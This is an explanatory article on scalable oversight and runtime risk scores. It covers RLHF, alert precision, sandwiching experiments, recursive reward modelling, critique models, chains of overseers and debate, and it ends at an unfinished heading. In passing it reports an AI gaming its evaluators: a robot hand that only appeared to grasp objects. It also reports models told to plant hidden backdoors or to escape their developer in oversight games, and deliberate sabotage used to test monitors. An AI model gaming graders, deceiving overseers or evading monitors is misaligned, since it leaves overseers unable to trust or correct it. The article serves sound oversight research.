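# Scalable oversight and runtime risk scores for supervising advanced AI

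## What scalable oversight and runtime risk scores are

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. The work may be too difficult to judge, or there may be too much of it to read. A runtime risk score is an automated estimate, made while a system is working, of how likely an action is to cause harm or how serious that harm would be. Companies that run AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands or sending messages, can use these scores to decide which actions to stop and which to show to a person.

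Scalable oversight and runtime risk scores both matter when one person supervises thousands of AI actions a day. That person sees only the few actions that an automated process selects, so the quality of the supervision is limited by the quality of the selection. The person must also be able to judge the selected actions, which is a separate problem.

### Training on human judgements

The need for oversight starts with how developers train AI models. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for good work, so developers have people judge samples of a model's output and train the model towards what those people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical reward.

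Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, demonstrated it on simulated robots and Atari games. A program acts in the simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the program trains to maximise the reward it predicts. These steps run at the same time, so the person keeps judging new behaviour and the reward model keeps being corrected.

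The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Chess ratings convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

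The method was attractive because it needed little human feedback. People judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements. Giving them took one person less than an hour, while the program accumulated about 70 hours of practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative answers that the model produced. A reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained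 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The method depends on people choosing well, because a reward model learns what people approve of, including whatever they overlook. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as a backflip. It doesn't help when people cannot recognise good behaviour either. OpenAI saw a small example of this in 2017, when a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators see depth. This fix was easy because everyone involved knew what a real grasp looks like.

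### From costly feedback to work beyond the overseer

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. (The abstract uses "scalable supervision" instead.) A designer may know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, but lack the resources to evaluate it often. For example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants the user to still be happy with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot trains on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can score well while leaving a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed letting the system see the true reward on a small share of its attempts, 10% in one suggested experiment,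 and having it learn which of the easier signals predict the true reward and when they stop doing so.

In this version, somebody can always get the answer with enough effort. The user could inspect the office and judge it correctly. Later writers dropped that assumption. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that once AI becomes generally intelligent, scalable oversight is about safety rather than saving human effort, since at some point the designers cannot tell whether the system is serving them or deceiving them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. They cite the 2016 paper for it, though that paper is mostly about the effort oversight takes. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), includes both concerns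 and attributes the problem to the large amount of effort frequent human evaluation takes and the complexity of what the evaluators have to judge.

Shortages of ability and attention call for different remedies. An overseer short of attention could judge any one item but has too many to review, so more reviewers, random sampling or a good way of sorting items by risk will all help. These measures do little for an overseer short of ability, who could not judge even a single item with plenty of time and needs a new source of evidence. Methods meant to provide that evidence include recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help people judge harder work, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

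Most of the early theory is about whether people are able to understand AI's work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that lack of attention will become a problem well before lack of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect human reviewers to be unable to keep up with the volume long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that output has risen while reviewers' comments per line of code have fallen. This fits their claim but doesn't settle it, since cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that attention is scarce. Because people cannot approve every action in an agent's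 long sequence, it recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is.

People who lack the time to review code can also lose the skill to do it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the same holds for professionals over years, people who stop reading code because there is too much of it may later be unable to understand it.

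Weak-to-strong generalisation, named after the paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tries to get more out of limited supervision. It trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that on one such problem, two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. They also report that one of the agents' best methods gave no gain beyond noise when tried with Anthropic's production training.

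Process supervision has people grade each step of a solution as well as its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 such grades and found that training on them produced better mathematical problem-solvers than training on grades of the final answer alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys newer methods that need fewer human graders. These methods have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the reference answer, so they only work on problems that have one.

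### Sandwiching: testing oversight on work that experts can check

Methods for supervising work that nobody can check are hard to test, because nobody can tell whether they succeeded. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks that experts can check but the overseers in the experiment cannot. The name refers to the model's ability, which sits between that of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and stop when they are satisfied. The experts then measure how well the non-experts did. If non-experts could pass this test on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, there would be some reason to trust the same method where no experts exist.

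Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial of this in 2022, in a simplified form. They did not modify the model, participants could only chat with it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced live experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far less capable than the systems of 2026. Five people worked on each test, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each group who had done better alone than the model, because the design requires overseers who know less than the model.

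| | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: calibration error | QuALITY: accuracy | QuALITY: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Four people with model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident people were and how often they were right. The accuracy results are encouraging, since people using the model scored higher than either people or the model alone, by about ten points or more on both tests.

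The two tests correspond to the two shortages. QuALITY participants could have answered by themselves given time, while MMLU participants often lacked the knowledge. The calibration columns show that, with the model's help, the QuALITY group's confidence became more accurate (the error fell from 17 to 7) and the MMLU group's became less accurate (it rose from 6 to 12). The participants' notes suggest why. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, but they often had no such check for a claim about, say, medicine. This is consistent with assistance working best where the person can still verify something, but with four people per test it is only a hint.

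Bowman and colleagues listed the weaknesses themselves. The most serious is that they showed participants the right answer after every question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers get no such feedback. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed the data and came to a less hopeful reading. On MMLU, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a very simple strategy: answer if you know, otherwise go with the model. That would raise the score without anyone having caught the model in an error. (Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove the point.)

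Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments with GPT-4, telling participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. The simple oversight methods they tried had no overall advantage, though reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

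Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, people without software expertise act as overseers, directing a model as it writes the requirements for a program. But Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company running such protocols in production.

### Oversight during training and at runtime

Most of the methods above use judgements to train the model, which affects everything it does afterwards. Runtime oversight acts on one piece of work while the system is doing it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer noticing that the system's performance is drifting and retraining it.

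A runtime decision has to arrive before the money leaves the account, while a training judgement can wait until tomorrow. A wrong verdict at runtime lets through one bad action or stops one good one, but a wrong verdict in training affects what the model learns. If the judge makes the same mistake consistently, training will push the model towards exploiting it, as with the robot hand. A runtime check doesn't create this pressure unless someone feeds its verdicts back into training, though a capable agent might still find a way around it.

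In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered having a robot ask a person before any potentially unsafe action, but noted that such actions might come too often or too fast for a person to judge. The robot would then need to judge well which actions are risky enough to ask about. Runtime risk scores serve this purpose and are usually computed outside the agent. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a safety check that is itself a trained model may fail silently on data unlike its training data.

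### What goes into a risk score and what comes out

A scorer can use an agent's actions, its stated reasoning or its internal activations. An action the agent is about to take, such as running a command or deleting a file, may reveal little about its purpose on its own. Stated reasoning, the text that many models write before they act, can reveal more, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known failures of agents that this text does not always match the computation behind the behaviour. Activations, the numbers inside the neural network as it computes, are closer to that computation, but using them requires access to the inside of the model and a second system that has learned to interpret them.

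A scorer's output may be a probability of harm, a grade of severity, or a yes or no. A 1% chance of wiping a customer database deserves more concern than a 40% chance of misfiling a note, but a scorer that reports only probability will rank the misfiled note higher. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors to consider: how high the stakes are, whether the action can be undone, and how much the agent's design allows it to do. A money transfer has higher stakes and is harder to undo than a change in a test environment.

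The system's operator can then use the score to block the action, to escalate it, which means sending the action or a record of it to a human overseer for a decision, or simply to inform a person, who decides what to make of it. Blocking and escalation need a threshold, the score at which they take effect. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but raises more false alarms.

### Error rates and the base rate

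Two numbers describe a scorer's mistakes at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The person who reads the alerts cares more about a third number, precision, which is the share of flagged actions that are in fact dangerous. Precision depends on both error rates and also on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous actions are among all actions. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

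precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are dangerous. A scorer that misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 9 dangerous actions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 1,000 | about 100 |
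| Alerts per day | about 1,009 | about 109 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Reading time at three minutes an alert | about 50 hours | about 5.5 hours |

A scorer that is right about 99% of harmless actions produces 111 false alarms here for every real one. Reading all the alerts would take six or seven people a full working day. Catching every harmful action would add only one real alert. With a tenth as many false alarms, one person could review all the alerts, but 100 of the 109 would still be false, and people who keep approving harmless requests tend to grow careless (approval fatigue). For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000.

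When the score is a probability, it should also be well calibrated, so that about one in ten of the actions scored at 10% turn out harmful. In Bowman's experiment, the participants' pooled answers were poorly calibrated. Those with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. In the invented company, a scorer that gave every action a risk of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated on average, but nobody could use its scores to choose which actions to check.

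Measuring any of this requires ground truth, the true outcome to test a judgement against. False alarms are fairly easy to count if people investigate the alerts, but misses are much harder. At the 1% false alarm rate, the scorer leaves 98,991 actions unflagged each day, one of them dangerous. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of these at random each day would find a dangerous one about once every 99 days. A quicker way to measure misses is to create dangerous actions on purpose. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. This gives a miss rate only for the kinds of sabotage somebody thought to try. Both approaches address a shortage of attention, and they assume that a person who looks at a dangerous action will recognise it.

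## Recursive reward modelling: trained assistants help people judge harder work

A person who cannot judge a piece of work alone may be able to judge it with help. In recursive reward modelling, the help comes from AI systems whose work was easy enough for people to judge at an earlier stage. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the method as a research direction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and warned that it might not succeed.

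The procedure starts with ordinary reward modelling and then builds on it:

1. People use a reward model to train an AI system, A₁, on a task they can evaluate unaided, as in the backflip experiment.
2. People judge the work of a new system, A₂, on a harder task, with A₁ as their assistant. A₁ might summarise material, supply background or solve a smaller problem that the person hands over. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and A₂ trains on it.
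3. If A₂'s task is also to assist people, A₂ can help them judge the work of A₃, and so on.

Leike and colleagues use the example of training a system to write fantasy novels. Judging one attempt means reading a whole novel, so feedback takes a lot of time. Assistants could instead extract the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, even if few could write a good novel. People would train the assistants by judging their reports, then use the reports to judge novels.

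In this example, somebody still has to check whether the plot summary is accurate, and the obvious way to do that is to read the novel. The assistant's work is simpler than the novelist's, but it may not be much quicker to check.

### Is evaluating easier than doing?

The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result takes less effort or insight than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but a proposed trip is quick to check. Similarly, academics often review papers they would have struggled to write.

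Leike and colleagues also give an exception, which is that judging an answer is as hard as working it out when the answer is only "yes" or "no". They argue that asking for an explanation makes judging the easier task again, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

The assumption is also much safer for some judgements than for others. A programmer can usually confirm a bug once somebody points it out, but confirming that a program has no bugs means searching all of it, which can be harder than writing it was. An assistant that points out faults therefore helps with the first task, but the person still has to decide what to conclude when it finds none.

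People also have to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If assistants report on a novel's grammar, plot and characters but nobody checks for plagiarism, training may well produce a system that plagiarises. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions.

### Iterated amplification

A month earlier, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a closely related method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next round.

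Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person could ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats a year and how long pineapples stay in storage.

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification. In the version of amplification that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested, the person divides up the task, and the model learns to imitate the result. The main difference in recursive reward modelling is that the person divides up only the evaluation, and the agent can do the task in any way that earns a good judgement. This gives the agent more room to find methods that no person would have thought of. Leike and colleagues expected imitation of expert reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but perhaps too weak to compete.

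Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A fixed program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment showed that amplification can work without anyone supplying final answers, though the researchers acknowledged that it couldn't establish whether people can split up real problems.

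### How errors compound

In the same experiment, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each correct answer required several correct answers at the level below. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one assistant would lead to larger mistakes in the next system.

Suppose a judgement depends on 20 sub-judgements, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For that chance to reach 95%, each sub-judgement would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

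Several things could improve these odds:

| Arrangement | Chance of a sound overall judgement |
|---|---|
| All 20 sub-judgements must be right | 36% |
| A person rechecks 5 at random and corrects any errors | 46% |
| A person rechecks the most doubtful ones and catches 80% of errors | 82% |
| Three independent judges vote on each sub-judgement | 86% |
| The overall judgement survives up to two errors | 92% |

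Random spot checks show how common errors are but otherwise help little here. Rechecking works far better when it targets doubtful sub-judgements, which a risk score is meant to identify.

The gain from voting depends on the judges making different mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safeguards in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Three copies of one model with the same blind spot would vote for the same wrong answer and leave the 36% unchanged.

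How much a few errors matter depends on the task. A comparison of two transport plans may be right even if one cost estimate is wrong, but one false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei were optimistic partly because amplification doesn't need perfect sub-answers. The model can learn from the joint answers of a person and several copies of itself as long as these are somewhat better than the answers one copy gives alone.

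### Summarising books piece by piece

Jan Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he co-authored three papers that tested parts of the proposal. The earliest, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), addressed how to judge a summary of a book without reading the book, which was the difficulty in the example of the novel.

Wu and colleagues cut each book into short passages, which a version of GPT-3 summarised. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, looking only at the text the model had been given for that step. At the higher levels, this text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries. The researchers estimated that collecting judgements on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

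The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote.

The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, as would happen if errors accumulated. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A person judging the next level up would have seen the summary but not the passage, and would have had no reason to object.

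More accurate sub-judgements wouldn't fix every failure of this kind. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the book summary misses it even if every chapter summary is good. One advantage of the method for oversight was that a person who doubted a specific claim could trace it down through the levels of summary to the original text.

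### AI-written critiques

In the other two tests, people judged the whole work with the help of a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of a text. Some worked without help, while others also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

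Help raised the share of the model's own summaries that people found fault with from 54% to 78%. People could have been accepting bad criticisms, so the researchers included summaries in which human writers had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to notice.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the summary's author accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |
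| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With help, people found more real faults, and the share of bad criticisms barely changed. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could write a criticism identifying the flaw. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but the researchers saw no clear sign that this ability was catching up with detection. A model may therefore detect a flaw without producing a criticism that a person could use.

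McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers had known faults to test against. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated reviews of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

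CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems it reported. Longer reviews included more real bugs but also more false ones, the same trade-off as in setting a threshold. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

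When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own work, with fewer invented or trivial faults. People working alone invented the fewest faults, but their reviews were less thorough. Contractors editing CriticGPT's reviews often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms, which doesn't help find bugs that CriticGPT missed.

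In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, though flagging answers for a second look is itself useful. A confident critique may also mislead a reader who would otherwise have been right.

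McAleese and colleagues called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling. Their code samples were short, and they did not test whether better reviews led to a better model after training. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), where AI models were both critics and judges, critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

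### A chain of overseers

The recursive part of the proposal, in which each generation of AI helps to supervise the next, is much harder to test. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed. In this chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks an even stronger one. No person takes part, so this is a simplified version of what Leike and colleagues proposed.

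Engels and colleagues treated each check as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer whose score equals its opponent's wins 50% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a separate score for each side of each game, and a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The researchers played many models against each other and fitted lines showing how skill in each game rose with the general score.

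The paper's reference case is a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. On Chatbot Arena, a model with that lead should win about 10 votes in 11. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the chance that every step would succeed.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
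| Mafia | Work out, with other players, which of them is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other three rates are far lower, but a player acting at random would almost never win those games. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

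Like the 20 sub-judgements, a chain fails if any step fails. Suppose that skill in a game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and that the game is even between equally able players. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. If the rules favour the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%. Engels and colleagues found more generally that extra steps help when the game favours the overseer, and that a single step is best when it favours the opponent.

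The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers played out only single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps from the fitted lines, assuming that failures at different steps are independent. The opponents were models told to be deceptive, and many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Changing the number of players in Mafia would probably change the result for that game.

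Which side gained more from general ability depended on the game. In Debate, more capable models made better judges but not more successful debaters, which is what a designer of oversight would want. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they didn't hide it any better.

### AI graders with written rubrics

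In 2025 and 2026, developers have been using a simpler method than a chain of assistants. Elasky and colleagues report that, for work a program can't check, training relies heavily on labels from human experts and ratings from AI models. They cite the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Qwen, and note that attempts to make AI ratings more reliable often depend on experts again, to design rubrics.

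A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as whether medical advice mentions a dangerous drug interaction. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the results add up to a score. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, works this way, using criteria written by physicians. Rubric grading uses recursive reward modelling's idea of splitting an evaluation into easier parts. But the expert only writes the criteria in advance, whereas Leike and colleagues wanted a person to make each judgement with an assistant's help.

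The graders' agreement with experts varies a good deal. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had AI models and pairs of experts grade answers to 101 tasks. The two best AI graders agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. By this measure, a good AI grader can stand in for a second expert. The experts' kappa of 0.59 also means that experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how accurate any grader can be shown to be.

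Other comparisons are less favourable to AI graders. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports, agreement between AI graders and people was at least 12 to 17 percentage points below the best agreement between people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with panels of three experts. The best judge picked the same overall winner as the expert majority 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. On individual criteria, the AI judges were stricter than the experts, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently.

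*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a higher figure, with the grader used in training agreeing with people on 89% of 664 criteria (kappa 0.76). Those people were two of the paper's authors, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement with outside experts. Each answer had about seven criteria, so if the disagreements were independent, the grader would have matched the people on every criterion for just under half of the answers.

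This matters less than it would in a proof, because a rubric score adds up many small verdicts, so random errors partly cancel out. But consistent errors, such as always giving credit for a confident tone, do not cancel, and a model in training can exploit them as the grasping robot did.

Running the grader again will not reveal such an error. In *Rubricon* (2026), one grader gave the same verdict on 97% of criteria across eight runs, which shows that it was consistent, not that it was accurate. Checking whether different AI models agree is not much safer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting rubrics for clarity, without using human judgements, made AI graders agree more with each other but no more with people. A developer who saw only the graders' verdicts would have taken this for an improvement.

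## Debate: two AI systems argue before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to make a grader's blind spots harder to exploit by adding a second AI system that is rewarded for exposing bad answers. The two systems argue before a judge less capable than either of them, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people cannot judge directly.

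### The rules of the game

In its simplest form, the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

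Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Debater A answers Alaska and debater B answers Bali, which sounds warmer. A points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. B replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the second statement would have chosen Bali without knowing about the passport problem, and one who stopped after the third would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the express service. The debate should therefore end when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

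A cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska, and A would lose. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for a destination includes beaches, prices, weather and much else, but the judge follows only one line of argument. If both debaters choose their moves well, how that line ends is evidence about all the lines they didn't take.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater does best by giving the true answer. The debaters choose their own answers, so both can give the same one. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting. One of their worries was that people might just keep their existing beliefs.

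The debates are only needed for training, and afterwards the system can answer questions directly. People don't have to judge every training debate, since a reward model can judge in their place.

### Narrowing a long claim to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a debate can settle a claim that the judge could never check in full. In a small version, debater A claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. A must divide its total between the two halves of the range, and debater B says which half's count is wrong. A then divides that count in the same way.

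| Range in dispute | A's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | 169 | 168 |
| 500 to 999 | 74 | 73 |
| 750 to 999 | 37 | 36 |
| 875 to 999 | 19 | 18 |
| … | … | … |
| 899 only | 1 | 0 |

After at most ten halvings, the dispute concerns a single number. In this example, A has to claim that 899 is prime, and the judge can confirm that it equals 29 × 31. The judge's only other task is to check that A's totals for the halves add up. If A had given the correct total, B would have had no false half to point to. A dispute about the first million numbers would take only 20 halvings.

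*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about software. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step. Its opponent disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

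### What a limited judge could decide in theory

To see how far debate could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program stands for a judge who can make only fairly quick checks. Which questions it can settle depends on the help it receives.

| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Name of the class |
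|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer alone | P |
| A proposed answer | Those with an answer that is quick to check | NP |
| A proposal and one objection | Those where the proposal must survive every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | Those a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

In symbols, A wins a debate of two statements about question q if

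∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that there is some statement x for which the judge's check H favours A, whatever B's reply y. Longer debates continue the alternation. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. One such problem is working out who should win from a given position in the board game Go, with a limit on the number of moves. A novice can't do this, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

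The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, but it gave them hope that a weak judge need not limit a strong system.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

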